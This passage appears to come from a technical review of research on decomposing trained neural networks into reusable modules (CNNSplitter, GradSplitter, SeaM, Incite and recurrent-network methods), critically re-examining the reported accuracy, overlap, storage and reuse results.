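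Imtiaz and colleagues start by removing the candidates that most favour other classes, and stop after removing 20% of the network because cutting more harmed the results. They don't use a separate restoring step. Neurons that respond about equally to every class survive, and they rely on these to recognise the other classes. For recurrent networks with ReLU, they keep a version of the older rule, removing neurons that never fire for the class and restoring those that fire for others.

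They handle the repeated weights in two ways. The "rolled" version makes one decision per neuron and applies it at every step. With 100 examples and ten steps, it treats each neuron's outputs as 1,000 separate observations. The "unrolled" version decides separately at each step, using only that step's 100 observations, and gives each step its own cut copy of the weights. This avoids the sharing problem but takes a lot of storage. Twelve modules for a ten-step network would need 120 copies of the recurrent weights, compared with one in the original.

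### Modules for sequences

Imtiaz and colleagues tested five arrangements of inputs and outputs, each on a different text dataset. For each arrangement, they trained simple recurrent, LSTM and GRU networks with one to four recurrent layers, for a total of 60 networks.

When a network outputs a sequence, one input can contain several classes. For example, a part-of-speech tagger labels every word in a sentence. The verb module outputs yes or no for each word, and the modules vote separately on each word. To build this module, Imtiaz and colleagues sort the training sentences into positive and negative examples separately for each word position. A sentence whose second word is a verb is a positive example for the second position, whatever its other words are.

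Translation needed a different definition of a module. The network translates English into French, German and Italian, and each module translates into one of these languages. Each is a complete translator with no yes/no output, so the modules do not compete with one another.

The table shows the average change when the modules replaced the original network. The first four rows are in percentage points of accuracy. The last row is in points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches reference translations. The Jaccard index again compares the modules with the original network, and is for the unrolled version where there is one.

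| Inputs and outputs | Task | Rolled | Unrolled | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One to one | Topic of a maths question (6 classes) | −0.17 | not applicable | 0.75 |
| Many to one | Purpose of a user's request (10 classes) | −1.24 | −0.19 | 0.86 |
| One to many | Toxicity of a comment (7 labels) | −22.92 | −0.51 | 0.86 |
| Many to many, one output per input | Part of speech of each word (12 tags) | −78.82 | −1.54 | 0.83 |
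| Many to many, whole sentence read first | Translation from English (3 languages) | +0.10 BLEU | −0.21 BLEU | 0.79 |

Imtiaz and colleagues report an overall accuracy loss of 0.6 points, which combines the one-to-one result with the unrolled results. A small loss is unsurprising when each module keeps about four fifths of the network. They consider the modules significantly different from the original, but any two modules this large must overlap by at least 0.6, which leaves little room for separation between classes.

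For parts of speech, the rolled and unrolled modules have the same average index, 0.83, but the rolled modules are 77 points less accurate. Accuracy evidently depends on which sixth of the weights is removed, and choosing what to remove at each step made a large difference. Imtiaz and colleagues attribute the rolled modules' failure to losing track of which labels tend to appear at which step. They did not test this, and some of the losses look too large for it to explain. One LSTM network for toxicity lost 94.59 points, which leaves it at most about 5% accuracy. A fault in how the modules' votes combine could also cause a loss that large.

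### Reusing and replacing recurrent modules

To test reuse, Imtiaz and colleagues compared two modules from one network with a new network trained only on the same two classes. They tried every pair of classes in each dataset, and every pair of languages. To test replacement, they replaced a module in the worst network for a task with the module for the same class from the best network. They also combined modules from different arrangements, and therefore from different datasets, if both accepted the same kind of input. The table gives the average changes, in accuracy points except for translation.

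| Source of the modules | Reuse | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| One to one | −0.05 | +0.07 |
| Many to one | −0.69 | −1.03 |
| One to many | −2.44 | −1.07 |
| Many to many, one output per input | −0.02 | −2.66 |
| Translation | +4.40 BLEU | +0.98 BLEU |
| One to one mixed with one to many | −6.22 | −4.64 |
| Many to one mixed with many to many | −3.25 | −9.81 |

Reusing modules within one dataset lowered performance only slightly, though the comparison did not include the original network restricted to the same two classes. Combining modules from different datasets lowered performance more, perhaps because separately trained networks produce scores on different scales.

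Replacing a module in a weak network with one from a better network for the same task was meant to repair the weak network, but accuracy fell in three of the four classification tasks. In each of those three, the drop was larger than the one cutting alone had caused in the unrolled version. The same mismatch in scores may be the reason.

Translation modules avoid this problem because they never compete. But decomposition probably contributed little to the 4.40 BLEU gain from reuse. The reused modules came from a network trained on three languages, while the comparison network was trained on two. Cutting a network into modules changed the BLEU score by only a fraction of a point on average, so the uncut three-language network would have shown about the same advantage.

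The April 2026 summary from Pan and Rajan's lab, *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse*, singles out translation as a success because a network can gain a new language through an extra module instead of retraining. Imtiaz and colleagues tested this by adding Ukrainian to their translator. An LSTM network trained on all the languages together averaged 32.12 BLEU. Adding a Ukrainian module cut from another multilingual network gave 31.94, and adding a small, uncut English–Ukrainian translator gave 32.53. When they replaced a faulty Estonian–English module, the cut replacement scored 20.89 and the uncut one 21.30. Developers could run the same small translators alongside the original network without decomposing anything.

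## Finding modules by search and by learned masks

The slicing methods choose what to cut by a fixed rule, such as whether a neuron fires for a class, and only afterwards measure how well the modules classify. The alternative is to try some masks, measure how well the resulting modules classify, change the masks based on the results, and repeat. *Patching Weak Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* (Qi, Gao and Sun, 2022) introduced CNNSplitter, a tool that does this for convolutional networks. In 2023 Qi and colleagues added GradSplitter, which replaces trial and error with gradient descent, the method used to train networks.

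Both tools also make a module smaller than the original network by deleting whole convolution kernels instead of setting weights to zero. Each kernel produces a grid of outputs, called a feature map, and each kernel in the next layer has a separate slice of weights for every input feature map. Deleting a kernel therefore removes its weights and one slice from every kernel in the next layer.

Suppose the first layer has three 3 × 3 kernels applied to a greyscale image, and the second has two kernels with three 3 × 3 slices each, so the layers have 27 and 54 weights. Deleting one kernel from the first layer removes 9 weights there and 18 from the second, leaving 54 of the 81 weights and no zeros to store or multiply. The drawback is that a kernel must be kept or deleted whole, even if a class needs only some of its weights.

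### CNNSplitter

VGG-16, a standard image classifier, has 4,224 convolution kernels. A mask keeps or removes each kernel, so each class has 2^4224 possible masks, a number with 1,272 digits. For ten classes, the search space is 10 × 2^4224.

CNNSplitter shrinks this space by keeping or removing kernels in groups instead of one at a time. For each class, it runs training images of that class through the network, sums the values in each kernel's feature map, and averages the sums over the images. It ranks the kernels by this average and groups neighbours in the ranking, so that kernels that matter for the class are not grouped with kernels that don't. A layer with fewer than 256 kernels gets 10 groups, and a larger one gets 100. VGG-16 has four of the smaller layers and nine of the larger, so a mask needs 940 bits instead of 4,224.

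Even 2^940 has 283 digits, so where the search starts matters. Some layers can lose 90% of their kernels with almost no effect on accuracy. CNNSplitter tests how sensitive each layer is to losing kernels, then creates random starting masks that drop 10–50% of the groups in sensitive layers and 50–90% in the rest.

It improves the masks with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. Each class has 100 candidate masks. In each round, or generation, the 50 best become parents, and the algorithm makes new masks by joining the first part of one parent to the last part of another. It then flips each bit with 10% probability. The search runs for up to 200 generations.

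To score a mask, CNNSplitter has to combine its module with modules for the other classes. The score, called fitness, is

fitness = a × accuracy + (1 − a) × mean Jaccard distance,

where the accuracy is that of the composed model, and the Jaccard distance between two modules is one minus their overlap. With 100 candidates for each of ten classes, there are 10^20 possible composed models. CNNSplitter avoids testing them all by starting with pairs of classes. It tests the 10,000 combinations for each pair on images of those two classes, keeps the best and joins them into larger models. A generation then takes about 80 to 95 seconds, whereas Qi and colleagues put the time without this shortcut at more than several years.

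The fitness function includes a distance term because full copies of the network would otherwise be hard to beat. Qi and colleagues set a to 0.9, so a rise of 0.1 in distance offsets a loss of 1.1 points of accuracy. On one of their networks, full copies would have a fitness of 0.81, calculated from test accuracy. The modules that CNNSplitter found have a fitness of 0.83, although they are 3.7 points less accurate.

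### Results for CNNSplitter

Qi and colleagues tested both tools on two types of network. SimCNN is a plain stack of 13 convolutional layers with 4,224 kernels, like VGG-16. ResCNN has 12 convolutional layers, 4,288 kernels and three shortcuts that add the output of one layer to that of a later one. They trained each on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. According to the 2022 paper, the SVHN networks recognise only the digits 0 to 4. The 2023 paper does not mention this, but it reports the same accuracies for these networks as the 2022 paper.

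In the table, accuracy and the share of kernels kept are percentages. The chance value is the overlap expected between random masks of the same size.

| Network | Original accuracy | CNNSplitter accuracy | Kernels kept | Overlap (chance) | GradSplitter accuracy | Kernels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCNN, CIFAR-10 | 89.77 | 86.07 | 62.0 | 0.47 (0.45) | 88.90 | 41.2 |
| SimCNN, SVHN | 95.41 | 93.85 | 52.8 | 0.38 (0.36) | 95.67 | 35.2 |
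| ResCNN, CIFAR-10 | 90.41 | 85.64 | 58.3 | 0.44 (0.41) | 89.08 | 40.6 |
| ResCNN, SVHN | 95.06 | 93.52 | 54.0 | 0.40 (0.37) | 94.70 | 30.5 |
| **Mean** | 92.66 | 89.77 | 56.8 | 0.42 (0.40) | 92.09 | 36.9 |

CNNSplitter lost 2.89 points of accuracy on average. Its modules have a mean distance of 0.58, which Qi and colleagues take as a sign that the modules really differ, but random masks would differ at least as much. In all four networks the overlap is slightly above chance, even though the fitness formula rewards low overlap. Keeping more kernels in sensitive layers than in others raises the overlap expected by chance, which could account for the small excess. The search started from random masks and apparently could not make the modules more distinct than those masks without losing accuracy.

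The choice of kernels affected accuracy, at least in SimCNN. When Qi and colleagues grouped kernels at random instead of by rank, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.07% to 36.50%. Keeping the ranking but ignoring layer sensitivity at the start gave 37.02%. In ResCNN, each of these changes lowered accuracy by less than 1.5 points. Because random grouping had so little effect there, ResCNN probably has many interchangeable kernels, in which case the kernels in a module are only one of many sets that would have worked.

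### GradSplitter

GradSplitter builds a module from the original network, a mask over its kernels and a head, a very small network attached to its outputs. Qi and colleagues write this as

M = mask ⊙ TM ⊕ head,

where TM is the trained model, ⊙ removes the kernels that have a 0 in the mask, and ⊕ attaches the head. The original weights never change. GradSplitter trains only the masks and heads, for all the classes at once, to minimise

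loss = cross-entropy + β × share of kernels kept.

Cross-entropy measures the composed model's error and is low when the model gives the right class a high probability. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.1 to keep the pressure to remove kernels mild. Unlike CNNSplitter's fitness, this loss has no term for the difference between modules, so it would not penalize ten modules for all keeping the same kernels.

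Gradient descent improves a network by calculating how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then moving each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. A mask of zeros and ones cannot change by small amounts, so GradSplitter stores an ordinary number x for each kernel and converts it into a mask value b, which is 1 if x is above zero and 0 otherwise. But moving x from 0.020 to 0.019 leaves b at 1 and the loss unchanged. The slope of the loss with respect to x is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent would never change x.

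The straight-through estimator gets around this by using two different rules. When the network classifies an image, it uses the true mask value, 0 or 1. When gradient descent calculates the slope, it treats b as if it changed one for one with x:

slope of the loss in x = slope of the loss in b, limited to the range from −1 to 1.

The loss has a slope in b because b multiplies the kernel's whole feature map, so one can calculate how a slightly weaker map would change the loss. If this slope is 0.5, weakening the kernel would lower the loss, and with a step size of 0.001, each step lowers x by 0.0005. If x starts at 0.020 and the slope stays the same, x reaches zero after 40 steps and the kernel switches off. If the slope later turns negative, x rises again and the kernel switches back on.

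The estimate is imperfect because it measures the effect of weakening a kernel slightly, while the method removes the kernel entirely, so an important kernel could look useless. In practice the method works well enough that SeaM, described below, uses it too.

All the stored numbers start above zero, so every module begins as a full copy. GradSplitter first trains only the heads for five passes through the data. It then repeats a cycle of five passes on the masks and heads together and two on the heads alone, for 145 passes in total. The passes on the heads alone let the modules recover from recent cuts. In a later test on 60 networks, the whole process took 98 minutes on average. CNNSplitter's generations total between two and four hours for each of the four networks in the table.

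### Why a module needs a head

A network's output layer is trained with every kernel present, so removing kernels can unbalance its scores. Qi and colleagues describe masked networks that give the module's own class the highest score for every image. Pan and Rajan's modules had the same fault after concern identification.

CNNSplitter takes each module's score for its own class and picks the class with the highest score, without using heads or yes-or-no outputs. A module like the one just described is useless on its own, but it can still work in this arrangement if its score is higher for images of its class than for others and the ten modules produce scores on similar scales.

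Modules can have good composed accuracy even when each is little better than guessing on its own. *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested Pan and Rajan's published ResNet-20 modules for CIFAR-100 one at a time, as yes/no classifiers. The modules averaged 59.45%, compared with 72.92% for the original network on the same task. Guessing would give 50% if half the test images showed the module's class, which seems likely from the figures. When Pan and Rajan ran all 100 modules together, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points.

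GradSplitter's head turns the masked network's ten scores into one probability. It has a layer of ten neurons followed by a single neuron, or about 120 trained numbers. Pan and Rajan's averaged "no" output does a similar job with fixed weights rather than learned ones. Because all ten of GradSplitter's heads train together, their probabilities become comparable.

Like Pan and Rajan's modules, these modules reject other classes partly by detecting them. The head can use a high dog score as evidence against a cat, so keeping kernels that detect dogs lowers a cat module's loss.

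### Size, storage and speed

GradSplitter lost 0.58 points of accuracy on average and kept 36.88% of the kernels in each module. In all four networks, it lost less accuracy and kept fewer kernels than CNNSplitter. The easier SVHN task lowered the average loss, with a loss of only 0.05 points compared with 1.10 on CIFAR-10. In the test on 60 more networks, all with ten classes, the modules kept 44% of the kernels and lost 0.40 points. Those networks were weaker, with about 80% accuracy before splitting, because Qi and colleagues had trained each of them on an uneven sample of the data.

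If ten modules each keep 36.88% of the kernels, the average kernel is in about 3.7 modules, so storing the modules separately takes 3.7 times as many kernels as the original network. Modules from the two networks that actually had ten classes kept 41% each, for a total of 4.1 times the original, and the total for the 60 later networks is 4.4 times. Storing modules separately therefore saves kernels only when a developer uses one or two of them, since three already hold more kernels than the original network.

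Counting kernels somewhat overstates the storage needed, because deleting a kernel also removes a channel from the kernels of the next layer. If every layer kept 41% of its kernels, a module would keep about 41% × 41%, or 17%, of the convolutional weights, and ten modules would together hold 1.7 times as many as the original. But a developer who wants all ten can avoid the duplication by storing the original once, along with the masks and heads. Ten masks of 4,224 bits each take up about 5 kilobytes.

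Computation falls less than the number of kernels does. On CIFAR-10, a GradSplitter module needs 54% of the original's arithmetic in SimCNN and 58% in ResCNN, so running all ten modules takes between five and six times as much as running the original. This is because GradSplitter cuts more from the later layers, whose kernels work on smaller grids and so need less arithmetic. In SimCNN, it keeps more kernels than CNNSplitter in the first six layers and fewer in the last seven. Qi and colleagues link this pattern to earlier findings that early layers detect general features and later ones detect features of particular classes. If so, the modules share the general features and differ mainly in the later layers, but the paper gives no overlap figures for GradSplitter to confirm this.

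On the networks from the later test, running ten modules one after another took 8.6 times as long as the original network. Running them in parallel was 28.6% faster than the original but needed 7.8 times as much graphics memory. Both are far better than the 2,065-fold slowdown of Pan and Rajan's published program. Qi and colleagues also used the modules to build classifiers for new tasks and to patch weak networks, which are better reasons to split up a network than reassembling it.

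### How much of the accuracy comes from the heads

GradSplitter trains its heads on labelled images, so its small loss of accuracy could be partly their work. One result gives an indication, apparently by accident. Qi and colleagues varied β, the weight on the share of kernels kept, for SimCNN on CIFAR-10:

| β | Kernels kept (%) | Composed accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54.4 | 89.19 |
| 0.05 | 43.9 | 88.92 |
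| 0.10 | 41.2 | 88.90 |
| 0.50 | 46.1 | 89.12 |
| 1.00 | 100.0 | 89.66 |

GradSplitter removed no kernels at the largest β, the setting that pushes hardest to remove them. Qi and colleagues explain that a large β can delete so many kernels in one pass that accuracy collapses. GradSplitter selects the most accurate modules it has produced, so it presumably went back to those from before the collapse. The last row is therefore a baseline of full copies of the network with trained heads. Its accuracy is 0.11 points below the original's 89.77%, so the heads do not improve accuracy when every kernel is kept. Removing 59% of the kernels lowered accuracy by a further 0.76 points.

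The heads' contribution once kernels are missing is harder to determine. CNNSplitter, which has no heads, lost 3.70 points on the same network while keeping 62% of the kernels. The heads may account for some of the difference, but CNNSplitter also searched less efficiently, handled kernels in groups and gave up accuracy for distance between modules.

Qi and colleagues do not report two experiments that would help. One would remove the heads from the finished modules and compare the modules' own-class scores directly, as CNNSplitter does. The other would train heads on random masks that keep as many kernels in each layer as GradSplitter's masks do. The second matters more for judging modularity, for the same reason Pan and Rajan's results needed a control with random cuts.

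### SeaM: one smaller network for a whole task

Developers often want a few classes together and don't need separate modules. Qi and colleagues give the example of a fire alarm that sends pictures to a Google service with around 20,000 labels, only to check for the label "fire". Their tool, SeaM, extracts a single smaller network from the original for the whole target task.

SeaM works much like GradSplitter. It starts from the complete network, keeps the original weights fixed, and attaches a one-layer head with an output for each class in the task. It then uses the straight-through estimator to minimise cross-entropy plus α times the share of weights kept, with α usually set to 1. SeaM's mask covers single weights instead of kernels, so it can cut much more finely. Unlike GradSplitter, it leaves zeros in matrices of the original size, so saving time depends on software that skips them.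 With one such program, DeepSparse, the cut networks ran in 42% less time on average, although they needed 75% fewer arithmetic operations.

Qi and colleagues tested SeaM on yes/no tasks for single classes and on groups of related classes. CIFAR-100 has 20 such groups of five classes. For ImageNet, they used 64 groups of 2 to 119 classes each.

| Task | Original network | Weights kept (%) | Original accuracy (%) | SeaM accuracy (%) |
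|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class against the rest | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 4.1 | 96.50 | 97.12 |
| One class against the rest | VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 9.6 | 86.82 | 92.93 |
| One class against the rest | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 11.1 | 95.64 | 95.81 |
| One class against the rest | ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 10.7 | 83.97 | 90.92 |
| Group of related classes | ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 14.3 | 68.29 | 82.76 |
| Group of related classes | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 10.8 | 78.83 | 85.63 |

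On average, SeaM kept 10.11% of the weights and raised accuracy by 5.85 points. This is a much larger reduction in size than any of the slicing methods achieved. Pan and Rajan's published ResNet-20 modules lost only 18.59% of their neurons.

The gain in accuracy is less meaningful, because the original network seems to have been tested on a harder task. Its 68.29% on the five-class groups looks like its accuracy when all 100 classes were possible outputs. Its yes/no score of 83.97% fits this reading, since a network that recognises 68% of the images of a class and almost never assigns other images to it would score about 84% on a test with equal numbers of both. Ignoring the other 95 outputs would have raised the original's accuracy on a five-class group without any cutting, and a lower threshold for a yes might have done the same on the yes/no tasks. Qi and colleagues also do not report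 results for the uncut network with a trained head, so their results cannot separate the effect of the cutting from that of the head.

They do compare SeaM with new networks of the same design, trained from scratch on only the target classes. These networks reached 77.15% on the CIFAR-100 groups and 75.56% on the ImageNet groups, well below SeaM. This is good evidence that reusing a trained network helps when there are few examples of the target classes, but it does not show that reusing a tenth of the network is better than reusing all of it.

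The ResNet-20 results also show that related classes can share many of their weights. A network for one CIFAR-100 class kept about 11% of the weights, and a network for five related classes kept about 14%. Five separate modules would hold around 54% in total. The published weight counts are heavily rounded, but the gap is too large for rounding to explain. Qi and colleagues suggest that the weights needed for an additional class may already be kept for the others. Separate per-class modules each store their own copy of these shared weights, which a single network for the whole task stores only once.

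### Inherited defects

Developers who reuse only part of a network might also inherit fewer of its weaknesses. Developers often download a public network and fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on their own images. Anyone can download the same network and use it to design adversarial examples, images with small changes that make the network give wrong answers. These images often fool the fine-tuned network too.

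Qi and colleagues tested whether SeaM reduces this risk. They adapted ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks to five sets of photographs: indoor scenes, birds, flowers, human actions and dogs. For each set, they used SeaM to remove about half the weights, then fine-tuned the rest. They designed adversarial examples using the public network and counted how many the fine-tuned network got wrong. They also tested ordinary fine-tuning and ReMoS, an earlier tool that removes weights according to which neurons are active.

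| Method | Accuracy, ResNet-18 (%) | Adversarial examples misclassified, ResNet-18 (%) | Accuracy, ResNet-50 (%) | Adversarial examples misclassified, ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 80 | 79 | 85 | 66 |
| ReMoS | 74 | 40 | 82 | 19 |
| SeaM | 79 | 19 | 84 | 14 |

SeaM cut the average share of successful attacks from 73% to 16% and lost only about one point of accuracy. Qi and colleagues attribute this to SeaM removing weights that are irrelevant to the new task and that fine-tuning on a small dataset would hardly change. ReMoS did less well, possibly because it removed only 10% of the weights in ResNet-18 and 3% in ResNet-50.

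Another explanation is that any large disturbance makes the new network less like the public one, so attacks designed for the public network fail. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, to ordinary fine-tuning on ResNet-18 reduced the attack success rate from 79% to 44%. With SeaM, the rate fell to 12%. Removing a random half of the weights before fine-tuning would show whether the choice of weights matters. The test also used only attacks designed on the public network, so the results do not show how well the fine-tuned network would resist attacks designed by someone with access to it.

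### Scoring neurons one at a time

Like a search, Incite, the tool from *Decomposition of Deep Neural Networks*, directly measures how changes to the network affect its output, but it alters and scores neurons separately instead of testing whole masks. Measuring so many alterations is slow, and *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering* (2025) describes this kind of analysis as extremely computationally intensive. Incite clusters neurons to reduce the computation, which makes it practical for networks with millions of weights.

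When neurons are scored separately, two that carry the same signal can both look unimportant, because altering one changes little if the other is enough. A search over whole masks avoids this problem because it can test removing both, which would lower accuracy.

Because Incite requires only a measurable output, it also works on regression networks, which predict quantities instead of classes. Each module predicts its own quantity, so the modules' outputs do not compete. Across the regression networks tested, the modules' average error was 18.56% higher than the original networks'. The modules were 1.83 times smaller than the originals and overlapped by 80%, compared with about 38% expected for random modules of the same size.

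CNNSplitter's modules are about the same size as Incite's classifier modules but overlap less, at 42% compared with 72%. The two tools cut different networks and count different units, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, CNNSplitter rewards low overlap and Incite does not, and the large gap suggests that overlap depends heavily on the method used to cut the modules. Low overlap from a method that rewards it is therefore weak evidence that the network itself keeps its classes separate.

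## Reuse experiments: building new classifiers from existing modules

A developer who wants to tell 0 from 1 can take the modules for those digits from a trained digit network, run both on each image and choose the class whose module gives the higher probability of yes. Most reuse experiments compare the accuracy of this classifier with that of a new network trained on images of 0s and 1s. Reuse is easier when both modules come from the same network than when they come from networks trained on different datasets.

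### Two classes from one network

Pan and Rajan tested every pair of classes in each of their four datasets, 180 pairs in all. They took the modules from the networks with four hidden layers, and for each pair they trained a new network of the same structure on images of just those two classes. This table shows the mean change for each dataset, calculated from their individual results.

| Dataset | Pairs where modules matched or beat the new network | Mean change in accuracy (points) |
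|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 36 of 45 (80%) | +0.40 |
| FMNIST (clothes) | 31 of 45 (69%) | −0.62 |
| EMNIST (letters) | 36 of 45 (80%) | +0.60 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 23 of 45 (51%) | −0.26 |

The mean change over all 180 pairs was +0.03 points. The worst result by far was for T-shirts and shirts, where the modules scored 52.4%, barely better than guessing, and the new network scored 84.7%. Without that pair, the mean for clothes would be +0.10 points.

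The 52.4% accuracy conflicts with other figures for the same modules. A module outputs yes when its probability of yes is above 50%, so the voting rule always picks the class with the highest probability. If the shirt module gives a higher probability than the T-shirt module on an image of a T-shirt, the composed model misclassifies the image, whether it uses only those two modules or all ten. At 52.4%, the two modules misclassify 952 of the 2,000 test images of T-shirts and shirts. The pullover and coat modules misclassify 240 images of those classes, and the sneaker and ankle boot modules misclassify 70. All ten modules together should repeat these errors and so make at least 1,262 mistakes, but their reported accuracy of 87.95% on 10,000 images means they made only 1,205.

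A fault in the test program might explain this. The T-shirt is the first class in its dataset, and pairs containing a first class (the digit 0, the T-shirt, the letter A or the first Japanese character) did worse than the new network in 27 of 36 cases. The other pairs did worse in 26 of 144 cases, and their mean change was +0.49 points. In Pan and Rajan's pseudocode, the "no" output comes first in every module except the one for the first class, where it comes second. A program that mishandled this difference could produce such a pattern, which the paper does not mention.

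*Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* reports a larger gain, 2.5 points on average, from far fewer tests. Pan and Rajan randomly picked four classes from each of three photograph datasets, which gives six pairs of classes per dataset.

| Dataset and network | New network (%) | Modules (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 89.8 | 96.4 | +6.6 |
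| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 96.8 | 96.1 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet subset, ResNet-20 | 92.3 | 93.8 | +1.5 |

Most of the gain comes from CIFAR-10, where the new networks performed poorly. One scored only 81.2% on its two classes, although the original network scored 86.7% when choosing among ten. Each new network was trained on a fifth as many images as the original and, like the original, lacked batch normalisation. The changes on CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet subset are too small to mean much. Each pair of classes has 200 test images in CIFAR-100 and 100 in the ImageNet subset, so both changes amount to between one and two images per pair.

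### The comparison with the original network

None of these experiments tests the original network restricted to the chosen classes, and neither do those of Imtiaz and colleagues on recurrent networks. The results therefore show that reusing a trained network can work about as well as training a new one, but they don't show that cutting it into modules helped. In Pan and Rajan's 2020 experiments it probably helped very little, because the ten modules together behaved almost exactly like full copies of the original network.

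Companies already restrict networks in this way. Pan and Rajan describe how Google stopped its photo service from returning the label "gorilla" after the service gave that label to a Black woman. When Pan and Rajan imitated this by removing the gorilla module from a set of 202, accuracy fell from 26.0% to 24.0%. Removing a module can only cause new mistakes on images of its own class, so accuracy should fall by about half a point at most, unless that class made up an unusually large share of the test images.

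One study does appear to make the comparison. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* split ordinary VGG-16 networks into modules with GradSplitter and Incite, then tested the modules on subsets of the classes. For CIFAR-10, it covered all 1,013 subsets of two or more classes. The paper's figures imply that the original network could choose only among the classes in each subset, although the paper does not state this. The original's reported average accuracy is 95.2%. Without the restriction, its average over all subsets of a given size would equal its ordinary accuracy of 92.6%, because every class appears equally often.

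| Classifier | Mean accuracy on CIFAR-10 subsets (%) | Mean accuracy on CIFAR-100 subsets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 95.2 | 78.2 |
| GradSplitter modules | 94.7 | 47.3 |
| Incite modules | 73.8 | 39.0 |

Neither tool's modules beat the uncut network. GradSplitter's came within half a point on CIFAR-10 but fell 31 points short on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 test may be somewhat unfair to GradSplitter, since it used default settings that Qi and colleagues had chosen for ten-class networks. On CIFAR-10, the modules kept 59% of the original network's weights with GradSplitter and 52% with Incite, so any two stored separately take up more space than the whole network. The same study obtained much smaller and more accurate modules by changing how it trained the original network.

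### The best module for each class

Modules might have an advantage over a single uncut network if developers can choose among several sources. Qi and colleagues tested this with the 60 networks mentioned earlier, ten for each combination of three designs and two datasets. Each network had trained on a different, uneven sample of the images, so each was good at different classes. The researchers measured each module's F1-score, which is high only if the module finds most images of its class and raises few false alarms. The dog modules from ten networks of the same design had F1-scores from 35% to 77%.

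The reuse experiments used a fifth of the test images to pick the best module for each class and the rest to test the resulting classifiers. In all 14 combinations tested, the composed model was more accurate than the best single network, by 5.18 percentage points on average. With the SimCNN design on CIFAR-10, for example, accuracy rose from 81.01% to 86.26%. Adding modules from a second design, ResCNN, raised it to 87.24%.

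The composed model draws on several networks trained on different images, while the best single network learned from only one sample. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that this advantage may disappear if the networks train on similar data. They do not test averaging the outputs of all ten uncut networks, a standard way to combine them that needs no modules. Pooling the images would also help where possible, since a SimCNN trained on a much larger share of CIFAR-10 reached 89.77% accuracy.

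### Classes from different datasets

Pan and Rajan also paired each digit module with each letter module and with each Japanese character module, making 100 pairs of each kind. On average, the digit-letter pairs scored 5.36 points lower than new networks trained on the same two classes, and the digit-Japanese pairs scored 8.28 points lower. Only six digit-letter pairs matched or beat the new network. The median loss for digit-letter pairs was 1.41 points, so a few very bad pairs account for much of the average loss.

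Their classifier for base-twelve numbers combined ten digit modules with the modules for A and B and scored 83.40%. A new network trained on all twelve symbols scored 91.45%. As with the pairs, they did not test uncut copies of the two original networks.

Modules from different datasets work badly together for two main reasons, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose we give an image of the letter A to the A module from a letter network and the 4 module from a digit network. The A module's yes score is 1.5 higher than its no score, which gives a yes probability of 82%. The 4 module's yes score is 2 higher than its no score, which gives 88%, so the composed model answers 4.

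One reason for the mistake is that the digit network never saw letters in training. It learned to separate 4s from the nine other digits, and an A, with its slanted stroke and crossbar, may look more like a 4 than like any other digit. If the network had also been trained with images of A as negative examples, the 4 module's lead might have been −1 instead of 2. The probability would then be 27%, and the composed model would answer A.

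The other reason is that separately trained networks may not produce scores on the same scale. Suppose the digit network usually gives real 4s a lead of 6, and the letter network usually gives real As a lead of 2. A lead of 2 for a 4 is then weak for the digit network, and a lead of 1.5 for an A is fairly strong for the letter network, yet 4 wins with 88% against 82%. Dividing all the digit network's logits by 3 would not change any of its own answers, but it would reduce the 4 module's lead to 0.67 and its probability to 66%, so A would win.

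With yes/no modules like these, a difference in scale matters only when both modules accept the image or both reject it. If one accepts and the other rejects, one lead is positive and the other negative, so rescaling cannot reverse their order. Teaching modules to reject unfamiliar classes would therefore prevent many of the mistakes caused by differences in scale.

Qi and colleagues observed the scale problem when they used modules to patch weak networks. One network's outputs could be larger than another's for every image. They therefore rescale a module's output o to

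(o − min)/(max − min),

where min and max are its lowest and highest outputs on training images of its own class. If those outputs run from 2 to 12, an output of 8 becomes 0.6. This puts modules on a more comparable scale, but it uses no images of other classes, so it does not teach a module to reject them.

The test with the best module for each class suggests that unfamiliar classes are the bigger problem, at least for GradSplitter. Those modules worked well together even though they came from separately trained networks, and each network had been trained on all ten classes. The evidence is indirect, because picking the best modules could have hidden some of the harm from differences in scale.

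### A pattern in the 2020 results

Many of the worst cross-dataset results in Pan and Rajan's table are for modules whose classes have the same position in their datasets. The digit 3 and the letter D, for example, are both fourth. The averages below cover all 200 pairs.

| Digits combined with | Same position, 10 pairs (%) | Different positions, 90 pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 74.4 | 96.2 |
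| Japanese characters | 77.2 | 93.2 |

Similar shapes do not explain this. The modules for 9 and J scored 61.8%, while 9 scored at least 85.4% with every other letter. The new networks averaged over 99% in all four groups, so the same-position pairs are not unusually hard to tell apart. For each digit and each second dataset, the lowest-scoring of the ten possible partners was the one in the same position in 16 of 20 cases, where chance would predict two. One of the exceptions is easy to understand, since the digit 1 did worst with the letter I, which looks like it, at 57.0%.

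Pan and Rajan do not mention the pattern. Each module keeps its yes output in its class's original position, so a test program that identified classes by position would confuse the digit 3 with the letter D. If that happened, the published averages overstate the loss from combining datasets. Leaving out the same-position pairs reduces the mean loss from 5.4 to 3.2 points with letters and from 8.3 to 6.7 with Japanese characters. The same confusion could have affected the base-twelve classifier, because A and B have the same positions as 0 and 1.

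The remaining losses are consistent with modules failing to reject unfamiliar images, and some modules reject them much less reliably than others. With Japanese characters in other positions, the module for 4 averaged 99.0% and the module for 3 averaged 81.6%.

### Adjusting modules to new classes

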